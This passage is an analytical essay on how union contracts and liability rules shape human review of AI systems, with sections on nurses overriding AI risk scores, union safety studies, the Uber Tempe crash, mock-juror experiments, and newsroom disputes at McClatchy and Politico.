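Job protection helps only with errors the nurse notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses notice 40 percent of a system's errors, object to half of those, and succeed in 80 percent of their objections. They would stop 16 percent of all errors. If a just-cause rule led them to object to 90 percent of the errors they noticed, they would stop about 29 percent. Even with complete job security, they could not stop more than 40 percent, because automation bias would keep them from noticing the rest.

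A nurse with six patients may accept a doubtful AI score because she doesn't have ten minutes to argue, not because she fears dismissal. Contracts commonly leave new employees without just-cause protection during probation, when they are probably least willing to contradict anyone. Just-cause protection also covers careless reviewers. If a nurse approves everything without looking, the hospital has to prove it before punishing her, which is hard when most of what she approved was right.

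More objections aren't necessarily better, because some will be false overrides. Suppose a missed error does three times as much harm as a false override. The nurse should then object whenever she thinks the software has more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong. If she fears for her job, she might wait until she is 80 percent sure. Protection that lowers her threshold to 40 percent adds only objections that are worth making on average. But if her threshold falls to 10 percent, the objections she makes when she is less than 25 percent sure will do more harm than good on average.

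All of this assumes that the reviewer can judge how likely the program is to be wrong, which takes training. In The American Prospect, researchers who study nursing homes write that unions are often the first and only place where workers learn about their safety rights, and that unions train them to identify and report hazards. A union that teaches workers well about back injuries may still know very little about how a program for predicting infections goes wrong, because the hospital and the vendor have most of that information.

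The threat of a grievance is also weaker for a single override than for a general practice, because the patient will probably have gone home long before any ruling.

### The study that nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to compare how often union and non-union workers in similar jobs override AI or report its errors. A good study could compare union and non-union hospitals that use the same warning software. Researchers would record each recommendation and how the nurse responded. Clinicians who didn't know which hospitals had unions would later judge whether the software or the nurse was right. Counting overrides alone would not show whether oversight was better, because nurses might override more often where their judgment is worse.

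The researchers would also need a fair comparison, because unionized hospitals may be larger, pay more or operate in states with stricter staffing laws, and any of these could affect how nurses review AI. They would do better to follow hospitals before and after a union election, and compare those where the union won with those where it lost. To find out what an override right adds, they could follow unionized hospitals before and after those hospitals add the right to their contracts.

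The study would have to be fairly large. By the usual statistical standards, it would need roughly 390 wrong recommendations in each group to distinguish nurses who correct 60 percent of errors from nurses who correct 50 percent. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, that means nearly 8,000 recommendations per group, and the real number would be higher because nurses at the same hospital tend to act alike. Busy hospitals could produce that many quickly. Finding enough hospitals with the same software and recent union elections would be harder.

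### What the nurses' survey found

The best-known figure on nurses' ability to override AI, the 29 percent who said they could not, comes from a survey National Nurses United conducted in early 2024. When the union announced the results, it gave this figure only for facilities that use devices to capture images and sound about patients, for instance to produce pain scores or assess wounds. In facilities that use software to predict a patient's outcome or risk of complications, 40 percent said they could not change the scores. Healthcare Brew and Hwang both report the 29 percent figure as if it covered all 2,300 respondents.

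Other figures from the survey also cover only some of the nurses. About 280 respondents, or 12 percent, said a computer generated their hand-offs with the help of AI. Of these, 48 percent, or about 130 nurses, said the automated hand-offs did not match their own assessments. Half of all respondents said their employer used software to rate how sick patients were, and 69 percent of that half said the ratings did not match their own. Nobody checked whether the nurses or the software were right.

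The survey covered only union members, so it can't show whether non-union nurses have more trouble overriding AI. It does show that union membership doesn't guarantee the ability to override it. Many respondents could not change a score they disagreed with, even though most probably had just-cause protection. Such protection would not help a nurse whose software rejects a different entry.

Nurses who had bad experiences with the software may have been more likely to respond, especially to a union that was campaigning to restrict it. The survey is also older than most of the hospital clauses on AI. Later in 2024, Mission Hospital in North Carolina agreed to a contract that, according to the union, prevents it from using AI without union approval. The New York override rights came in 2026. Repeating the survey at hospitals with and without such clauses would be a cheap first test of whether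 the clauses have changed anything.

### Whether union workers report more hazards

The evidence on older kinds of hazard is much better. Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, compared American workplaces where a union barely won an election with workplaces where it barely lost. Because only a few votes decided the result, the two groups should have been very similar beforehand. The researchers matched 31,052 workplaces that held elections between 1985 and 2009 to records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces.

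A union win led to about 7 more inspections a year for every 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of about 30. The whole increase came from inspections that followed a complaint rather than those OSHA scheduled on its own, which is what we would expect if the union was the cause. Sojourner and Yang also estimate that a union win made a union representative about 27 percentage points more likely to accompany the inspector.

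These extra complaints do not seem to have been frivolous. Inspectors were about as likely to find a violation whether the union had won or lost. If unions had encouraged people to complain about everything, inspectors should have found violations less often after a union win. This is probably the nearest thing to evidence about false overrides, and it favors the unions. But a worker can take weeks to decide whether to complain to OSHA, while a nurse may have to decide about an alert in seconds. Union staff may also have filed some of the complaints themselves.

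The vote totals suggest that companies or unions sometimes changed the result of a very close election, which weakens the comparison. Sojourner and Yang therefore also adjusted for each workplace's record before the vote. The two groups' earlier records were similar.

More complaints did not clearly lead to fewer injuries. Sojourner and Yang found no significant effect on injuries, although their data missed most workplace deaths. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) also used close union elections, with better accident data, and found no detectable effect on the average accident rate. Unions seemed to lower rates further at workplaces that already had fewer than two cases per 100 full-time workers.

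Unions can also get employers to follow reporting rules they would otherwise ignore. American nursing homes must report workplace injuries and illnesses to OSHA, but only 40 percent did so between 2016 and 2021. *The Effect Of Labor Unions On Nursing Home Compliance* (Dean, McCallum and colleagues, 2023) compared how reporting changed in homes that unionized and homes that did not. Two years after unionizing, homes were 31 percentage points more likely to report than non-union homes. Managers submitted the figures, so this isn't evidence that individual caregivers spoke up. The finding is more relevant to a sign-off rule, which an employer may also neglect unless someone is watching.

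### Injuries and deaths in coal mines

Coal miners' unions have had something close to an override right for decades. Under the United Mine Workers' national contract, a mine's safety committee could shut down a dangerous section in extreme cases. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) studied 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010. After adjusting for differences such as size, age and location, she found that union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths than non-union mines.

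Yet the union mines reported about 35 percent more injuries of other kinds, such as strains that build up over time, and about 15 percent more injuries in total. The total alone would therefore have made union mines look more dangerous. Morantz attributes this to union miners reporting more of their injuries. Miners who fear for their jobs may not report a sore back, whereas deaths are hard to hide. Donado found another reason to distrust simple comparisons. Union workers in general report more nonfatal injuries than other workers, but following the same individuals over time reduces the gap by about 40 percent.

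If nurses at a unionized hospital report twice as many AI errors as nurses elsewhere, the software may be worse, or the nurses may just feel safer reporting. To tell which, researchers would need to count something that doesn't depend on willingness to report, such as planted errors or confirmed harm to patients.

Union mines differed from nonunion mines in many ways. They had an average of 193 full-time workers, compared with 58, and were more than twice as old. Morantz could adjust for those differences but not for miners' experience or pay. Earlier researchers mostly thought that dangerous mines were more likely to unionize, which would make unions look less effective than they are. When Morantz looked only at the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, the drop in traumatic injuries was about 10 percent and could have been due to chance, though the drop in deaths was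 still large. She gives this result little weight because more than half of these mines had been through a major disruption, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production, around the same time.

The union's effect also took years to appear. Union mines had no clear advantage in traumatic injuries between 1993 and 1998, but had about a third fewer after that. Morantz thinks the most promising explanation is that the union had spent years training local safety committees. One union official told her, "It can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture." Hospital software may change several times within a single three-year contract, so nurses' unions would have to train people much faster.

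The benefit was greatest in the largest mines, and the smaller half of mines showed no clear reduction in traumatic injuries. Small mines may have had too few people to run an active safety committee. If so, an AI clause may do more at a big hospital system than at a local newspaper with a dozen journalists.

### Nurses' unions and patients

Miners who speak up are protecting themselves and their coworkers, so studies of patients are a closer match for a nurse who overrides software to protect someone else. *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Dube, Kaplan and Thompson, 2014) compared 39 California hospitals where nurses voted for a union with 11 where the union lost. It tracked 13 outcomes that earlier research had linked to the quality of nursing, including infections and pressure ulcers. After the vote, 12 of the 13 improved at the hospitals where the union won, relative to the others.

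The average improvement was small, about 6 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much hospitals normally differ). Only two individual outcomes clearly improved. Metabolic problems such as diabetic shock fell by about 17 percent, and disorders such as delirium and depression fell by more than half. Deaths did not clearly change.

Hospitals where nurses organized had already been getting worse, so the choice of comparison matters. Dube and his coauthors found no overall improvement when they compared these hospitals with all other California hospitals and ignored this decline. They found an improvement after adjusting for each hospital's trend. Hospitals where the union lost are a better comparison because nurses there had also tried to organize, but there were only 11.

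The same problem affects simpler studies on both sides. *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?* found that deaths from heart attacks were 5.5 percent lower at California hospitals with unionized nurses, but it compared different hospitals rather than following them as they unionized. Center for Union Facts' *Unionized nursing homes in California receive lower quality scores* (2026), from a group that campaigns against unions, found that union presence appeared to lower a home's federal rating by almost 10 percent. That gap could exist without unions doing any harm if workers tend to organize in homes that are already in trouble. A study of 2013 to 2021, summarized in the John A. Hartford Foundation's *Health Affairs Publishes New Age-Friendly Health Papers in February and March*, found no evidence that unions reduced the quality of care in nursing homes, although the homes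 used fewer hours from registered nurses and more from practical nurses, who have less training.

Dube and colleagues can't tell whether patients did better because of higher pay, more staff, better morale or nurses who spoke up more. The biggest improvement came in the year of the election, but a new union usually needs many months to negotiate its first contract, and Sojourner and Yang note that only about half of newly certified unions get one. Just cause and arbitration clauses therefore probably weren't responsible for most of the early gains. Perhaps nurses felt more confident after winning, or managers started listening to them. Either explanation would support the idea that unions improve care, but not that a particular clause does.

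Strikes that pressure hospitals to listen to nurses can also hurt patients. Dube and his coauthors cite research by Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner, who found that the average nurses' strike raised hospital deaths by more than 18 percent. Strikes are rare, so they don't cancel out the benefits of a union that improves care every day. But the New York nurses won some of their AI clauses through strikes, so a full account of how those clauses affected patients would have to include what happened during the strikes.

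### Required crews on the railroads

Unions have also defended jobs on safety grounds after the original work had disappeared. The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no boiler fire, but a 1937 agreement between American railroads and their unions kept firemen on most of them. The unions argued that the fireman was a second lookout and could take over if the engineer fell ill.

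A Canadian royal commission in 1958 and an American presidential commission in 1962 concluded that diesel freight and yard trains could run safely without firemen. The American commission found that other crew members could do most of what the firemen still did, including keeping a lookout. Congress sent the dispute to arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators let the railroads phase out about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service.

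The evidence on safety was not completely one-sided. A federal court struck down Arkansas laws that required larger crews after finding that they did little for safety. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968, holding that the legislature was entitled to weigh the conflicting evidence itself.

The more recent dispute is over whether a freight train needs a conductor as well as an engineer. When the Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less dangerous. American freight trains rarely ran with one person, and accident reports generally didn't mention crew size. The agency dropped the proposal in 2019, saying the safety data did not support it. A court threw out that decision, and in 2024 the agency adopted a rule that generally requires two people, with exceptions.

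In 2013 an oil train that a lone engineer had parked for the night rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators found that the engineer had not set enough hand brakes, but they could not determine whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

An AI reviewer's job could become unnecessary more gradually than the fireman's did. It was obvious when the boiler fire was gone, but a program that has become more accurate looks the same to the person checking it. Hospitals and newsrooms could record how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce, starting when the software is installed, and a union could make that record a condition of the contract.

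## Who is blamed when a reviewed AI decision goes wrong

A log of the errors that reviewers correct could also record the errors they missed and who missed them. A union contract can protect those reviewers from only some kinds of blame. For example, it can stop a hospital from firing a nurse, but it can't stop a patient from suing her.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person at the controls of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation instead, by taking the blame when the system fails.

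One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they estimated it from the level in a tank, which made it seem that there was plenty. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, yet early headlines blamed human error.

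Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure. A sign-off rule could have a similar effect in a newsroom if the publisher treats an editor's approval as proof that the system worked. Every mistake that readers find would then count as the editor's.

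Elish does not claim that such operators did nothing wrong, or that anyone necessarily planned to blame them. She also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months studying the cause.

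That counterexample is a problem for unions. Workers who could not have known about an error may be fairly safe from blame, but those who had some information and some power to act are exposed. A clause that gives workers the power to override the AI but not the time to use it may make them easier to blame.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents.

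The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else, and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if the crash was already unavoidable. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's.

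That left Vasquez, who spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, as video from inside the car shows. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers disputed part of this account, saying that she was looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone, on the passenger seat.

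Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Five months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. Its cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. It still named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. The agency says it does not assign blame, but a person it names as the cause may see little difference.

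Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault. In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but she gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only." She received three years of supervised probation.

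The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Her definition covers people with limited control over the system, and Vasquez could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road. But Uber chose the braking rules, the crew size and the level of supervision, and only Vasquez faced a criminal penalty. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state.

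A staffing rule in a union contract could have kept the second operator in the car, which might have prevented both the death and the prosecution, although no contract could have bound the prosecutor. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

### Discipline, licenses, lawsuits and reputation

Prosecutions of this kind are rare. A nurse or editor who makes a mistake with AI is more likely to worry about losing her job or license, being sued, or damaging her reputation. A union contract protects against some of these much more than others.

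A union contract has the most control over discipline, which the employer imposes on the worker. A no-discipline rule would go further than a just-cause standard by exempting certain mistakes altogether. National Nurses United's standard would do this for nurses who override AI, and the European directive does it for people who oversee platforms' decisions. Neither clearly covers a hospital nurse who accepts a wrong recommendation in good faith, so a union would have to ask for that protection separately. The rule would also need an exception for recklessness, such as approving results without opening them.

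A state board can suspend or revoke a nurse's license even if an arbitrator has cleared her, because the board is not a party to the union contract. The contract could still help her defend herself by requiring the hospital to pay for a lawyer, hand over the software's records and keep any warning she gave that she was too busy to check its output properly. Nurses' unions already use forms to record a nurse's objection to an unsafe assignment.

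Airlines have a partial solution that hospitals could copy. Under Aviation Safety Action Programs, an airline, the federal regulator and usually the employees' union sign an agreement that generally protects workers who report their own unintentional mistakes. Because the regulator signs it, the agreement can limit action against a pilot's license.

*Civil liability* means having to pay damages for an injury. An injured patient will usually sue the hospital, because American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work and because the hospital has more money. The patient may also sue the nurse and the software vendor. A contract between the hospital and the union can't take away the patient's right to sue or decide for a jury what counts as negligence. It can include *indemnity*, a promise that the employer will pay a worker's legal costs and any damages she owes.

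Many hospitals already insure their nurses, so an indemnity clause would matter most where the insurance runs out or the hospital tries to blame the nurse. Even then, the clause wouldn't clear her record, because insurers must report malpractice payments made on behalf of a named nurse to a federal data bank that hospitals and licensing boards can consult. A legislature could do more. The California bill, for example, would shield health workers from liability for AI errors.

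A worker's reputation can suffer even if no one has ruled on who was at fault. The damage falls on whoever's name the public sees, whether in a police chief's statement or at the top of an article. A contract can let a worker withhold her name or make the employer disclose that it used AI, but it can't control what readers or future employers conclude.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

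If a case does reach an American jury, experiments suggest that a clinician who rejected correct AI advice will do worse than one who accepted wrong advice. In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist, including one over missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for that case. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 people, published in Nature Health in March 2026.

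| What the mock jurors read | Share who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI (2025) | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too (2025) | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it misses things (2025) | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding (2025) | Nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI (2026) | Nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result (2026) | 53% |

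Half the mock jurors faulted the radiologist for missing the bleeding when the AI also missed it, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it, although the patient's injury was the same in both cases. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both studies, says the risk of disagreeing with AI gives radiologists an incentive not to do it.

A rough calculation shows how strong that incentive could be, assuming that a radiologist cares only about losing in court and that either kind of mistake is equally likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the AI has a chance *p* of being wrong, following it carries a risk of 0.50 × *p*, and overriding it carries a risk of 0.75 × (1 − *p*). Overriding is safer for her only when *p* is above 60 percent. If the two mistakes do equal harm, patients would want her to override whenever *p* is above 50 percent. If she read the scan twice, 53 percent replaces the 75 percent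 figure, and her threshold falls to about 51 percent.

Reading the scan first therefore seems to remove most of the extra blame, at least in this scenario. It is less certain that it helps people catch the AI's errors, but the reduced blame gives a union a second reason to ask for it. The union would also have to ask for more time, since a second reading takes longer.

An older line of research used a cancer case. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*,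 repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose at 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised something else. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it had not. Following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by about 0.4 points with either dose, slightly more than the 0.3 points gained by giving the standard dose.

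The differences are modest, and every average was above the middle of the scale. The German physicians' ratings are relevant because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases. They rated the nonstandard dose about 6.1 when the AI supported it and 5.3 when it didn't, but for the standard dose the difference could have been chance. Experts on a licensing board might also be harder on a nurse who departed from both the software and usual practice, though no one in the study judged a nurse.

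All these participants read a short summary and answered alone. A real jury hears weeks of testimony and argues about it, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. But hospitals' lawyers and insurers may well read these studies, and a nurse who hears from them that disagreeing with the AI is risky could change how she works.

### A nurse who follows a wrong rating, and one who rejects a right one

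Suppose a hospital uses software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one case, the software rates a feverish patient as low risk, and the nurse accepts the rating and doesn't call a doctor. In the other, it rates the same patient as high risk, but the nurse dismisses the warning as another false alarm. In both cases, the patient has sepsis and gets antibiotics six hours late.

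If the contract has only a bare override right and an ordinary just-cause rule, the override right does little for the nurse who accepted the low rating. Her manager can even use it against her, because she was free to disagree and didn't. The hospital would still have to prove that a careful nurse would have noticed the problem. A licensing board would probably ask much the same thing, and the software's rating would be only a partial defense. The patient would most likely sue the hospital. If she wrote only "low risk" in the chart, nobody could tell later whether she had examined him.

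The clause encourages the nurse to rely on her judgment but does little to protect her when that judgment is wrong. If she is disciplined for dismissing a correct warning, she can tell an arbitrator that the contract allowed her to. The hospital will reply that it is punishing her for poor judgment, not for overriding, and will cite the warning as its best evidence. The patient's lawyer will use the same warning in court, and the radiology experiments suggest it would hurt her defense.

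A contract could also include a no-discipline rule for good-faith decisions, a log of reasons, and indemnity. If the no-discipline rule covers accepting the software's advice as well as rejecting it, both nurses keep their jobs unless the hospital can show recklessness. Indemnity pays for both nurses' lawyers and any damages. Neither the no-discipline rule nor the indemnity binds the licensing board.

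The log can help or hurt the second nurse. If she wrote "pulse and blood pressure normal, fever since surgery, recheck in an hour", she has evidence that she considered her decision, which may persuade the board as well as the hospital. If she wrote "false alarm" four seconds after the warning appeared, the log is evidence against her, and the patient's lawyer can probably obtain it.

Hospitals will also usually require nurses to log reasons only for overrides, because a nurse who accepts fifty ratings in a shift won't write fifty explanations. That makes overriding a rating more work than accepting it, so nurses would probably override less often. A better log would automatically record what the software displayed, how many patients the nurse had and how many other alerts she received that hour. Those facts would show how much control she had, whether she accepted the rating or overrode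 it.

The added terms could also indirectly help patients. A hospital that can't fire the nurse and has to pay any damages she owes can't save much by blaming her, so it has more reason to fix the software or give her time to check it.

### Reporters who refused to lend their names

Journalists at McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, have fought over bylines, the simplest way to assign blame for an article. The company introduced a "content scaling agent", a tool powered by Anthropic's Claude that turns reporters' stories into summaries, video scripts and versions for particular audiences. Staff at the Tacoma News Tribune found that it had rewritten a colleague's story about a dog that rides in a motorcycle sidecar. The new version was "choppy and charmless" and no longer had his byline, according to a Northwest Labor Press article quoted by Phillips in *WHAT WE'RE READING*.

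While that reporter lost credit for his work, others worried about being credited for work they hadn't done. At a meeting on March 17, 2026, Kathy Vetter, a McClatchy executive, said that where reporters had no contractual right to remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name". Where they had that right, the company would use their work without crediting them. Another executive, Eric Nelson, said the names would show "authority" to Google, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. McClatchy wanted the trust that readers and search engines place in a reporter, but the reporter would be the one embarrassed if the summary was wrong.

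Ten days later, more than 30 journalists at the Sacramento Bee told management that they would withhold their bylines from the tool's stories. The executive editor met union leaders on April 1 and reaffirmed that the paper would not add reporters' names to AI-generated stories, The Washington Times (2026) reported. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair at the Bee, said in the Columbia Journalism Review article *Fighting the Machine* (2026). Several McClatchy unions also filed grievances, arguing that the company had not given the advance notice their contracts require for major technological changes.

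For a time, the credit on an AI version depended on the paper's union. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had none, wrote "Reporting by" and the reporter's name, then noted that AI had assisted. The Miami Herald described the text as produced using AI and based on the reporter's original work. Some stories in The Sacramento Bee named the editor instead, which seems fairer, since an editor who runs the tool and approves the result has more control over it. Others credited only "The Sacramento Bee staff", so no individual was named who could answer for a mistake.

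All seven journalists at the Centre Daily Times asked McClatchy to recognize a union after the newsroom rolled out AI, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. Their contract lets them withhold bylines from AI-assisted stories "without penalty", The NewsGuild reports. This explicitly protects reporters from discipline for withholding a byline, but not for missing an error in AI copy. McClatchy's contract with journalists in Washington and Idaho bars the company from using AI to impersonate reporters and requires it to tell readers about AI-generated content, according to KNKX (2026).

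Penalties can also be informal. Bryan Clark of the Idaho News Guild told CJR that reporters feared falling behind in page views, which managers track, if they kept their names off the tool's stories. A ban on penalties should in principle cover a poor review based on those numbers, but the union would have to prove that the review resulted from the withheld bylines. Layoffs are even harder to challenge. In September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 members of the union, about 40 percent of those it represents at the company, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). A no-penalty term would help one of them only if the union could show that the company chose her because she had refused a byline.

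Withholding a byline protects the reporter but doesn't correct the article. McClatchy says in its description of the tool that people must review its output before publication, and the reporter who covered the story is probably the most likely to notice the AI's errors. If she refuses any involvement with the AI version, an editor who knows less about the story will check it. A union could ask for her right to see and correct the AI version as well as her right to withhold her byline.

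### When no one has to answer

Employers can fairly object that these protections might leave nobody responsible. A reviewer who can't be disciplined, pays no damages and isn't named has less reason to look carefully. Elish partly agrees, writing that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because society can't hold a machine to account in the same way. In the Therac-25 accidents, her example of operators escaping blame, so many programmers and executives had a part in the machine that it was hard to say which of them should answer for it.

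American aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it. Elish thinks this no longer reflects how much of the flying the software does, but the rule at least pairs responsibility with authority. A hospital that wants a nurse to answer for an AI's advice could similarly be required to give her the authority to reject it and enough time to decide.

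Some employers are reluctant to make human review a contractual obligation. The New York Times' editorial principles prohibit using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. But in bargaining in April 2026, management resisted putting a human oversight requirement into the contract, arguing that it needed flexibility because the technology is changing, according to CJR. Such a requirement would make the paper answerable to an arbitrator for violations, whereas it now answers mainly to its readers if it breaks its own principles.

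A contract could also require the employer to name the manager who approved the system and decided how many people would supervise it. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager before the Tempe crash, so no one in that role had to explain why Vasquez, who was named in the police report, was alone in the car.

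## Whether the clauses are enforced

Politico's journalists persuaded an arbitrator in 2025 that the company had broken the human-oversight requirement in its union contract, the kind of requirement that The New York Times' management resisted. Nurses at Montefiore are using their own AI clause to challenge the hospital's elimination of 12 nursing jobs, so far without a ruling. Very few other disputes over AI clauses seem to have gone this far. Dozens of other newsroom contracts mention AI, but nobody knows how many of those employers comply and how many break a clause without the union noticing. The two cases show what makes a clause easier or harder to enforce, but they can't show how often employers comply.

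### What Politico promised

The journalists' local, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), has published the contract, which runs from February 2024 to January 31, 2027. Its article on AI begins, "POLITICO may adopt new AI technology." The company must give at least 60 days' notice of new AI that will "materially and substantively impact" the journalists' job duties, and bargain over the effects if the union asks. If the two sides haven't agreed when the time runs out, Politico "may implement its final proposal without further bargaining". Under this term, the union can delay a tool by about two months but can't stop it.

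A separate sentence in Politico's contract requires human oversight when the company or its employees use AI to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering", and says that this use must follow the company's standards of journalistic ethics. The contract gives collecting, organizing, recording and maintaining information as examples of newsgathering, but not writing or publishing. The sentence also doesn't specify who must provide the oversight or whether it must happen before publication.

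The contract bans strikes during its term and sends disputes about its meaning to the grievance procedure. The arbitrator can interpret the contract but can't add to it. The AI article sets no penalty for a violation, while the East Coast port contract sets a penalty of $10,000 a day.

### Two products and their mistakes

Politico ran AI-written "Live Summaries" at the top of its homepage during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and again for the vice-presidential debate that October. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars, and credited political actions to the wrong people. The union says Politico quietly removed these errors instead of following its usual correction process.

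Some editors may have been monitoring the summaries. MediaPost's *AI Fail*, which draws on a report by the journalism site Nieman Lab on the hearing transcript, describes the summary tool as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. An editor in that position may have the authority to fix a summary, but she reviews in name only because the next one appears before she has read it.

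Politico launched Capitol AI Report-Builder in March 2025. The tool, developed with an outside company, Capitol AI, let Politico Pro subscribers generate policy reports from Politico's archive. No editor read the reports. *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports that a staff member asked the tool what the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, two groups that don't exist, were lobbying Congress about. The tool answered that the basket weavers were worried about data privacy and that the plumbers supported a bill on taxing tips.

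Few subscribers would ask about an imaginary lobby, so that test doesn't show how accurate the tool was in ordinary use. A more worrying mistake was a report that discussed the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, which the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022, after Politico itself broke the news that it was going to. Politico's product team corrected this and some other errors that the newsroom had pointed out. Journalists did catch mistakes, but nobody had assigned them to check the tool, and subscribers could have read the reports before they were corrected.

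### Fifteen months to a ruling

The dispute began with a grievance in August 2024. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* gives that date for the grievances over both products, but Report-Builder wasn't available until March 2025, so the August grievance can only have covered the convention summaries.

A grievance on behalf of the whole union should have an arbitrator about 14 weeks after the union files it, if both sides use all the time the contract allows. But the contract sets no deadline for the hearing or the ruling. The dispute over the four-day convention went to a hearing on July 11, 2025, and the arbitrator ruled on November 26.

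Asked at the hearing whether he would publish some of Report-Builder's faulty output as articles, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz said no, because it did "not reflect reality". But according to *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025), he argued that the newsroom's standards didn't apply because the tool sat "outside the newsroom". The product and engineering teams had built it, and editorial workers didn't review its output. By that reasoning, a company could avoid a duty to review AI output by assigning nobody to review it.

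Workers told Reiber (*AI in Court*, 2025) that Politico at first called the convention summaries "just transcripts" and said they didn't affect reporters' jobs because reporters don't transcribe things. If that was right, the summaries fell below the contract's threshold for requiring notice. Politico's leaders also compared Report-Builder to a search engine and stressed that it was still in testing.

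Politico's argument had some basis in the contract. A program that writes reports from finished articles is arguably not gathering news, and another arbitrator might have ruled for Politico on that point. The union could reply that the contract's examples of newsgathering include organizing information, which is roughly what Report-Builder did with the archive.

The arbitrator sided with the union. CWA says Politico violated two separate duties, to give notice and bargain and to provide oversight, and NewsGuild reports that he found both violations for both products. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Most public accounts of the award come from the union, which has quoted only a few sentences, so it's hard to tell how he dealt with the word "newsgathering". Management hasn't publicly disputed the result, and Politico's chief executive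 and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reprints their message in full.

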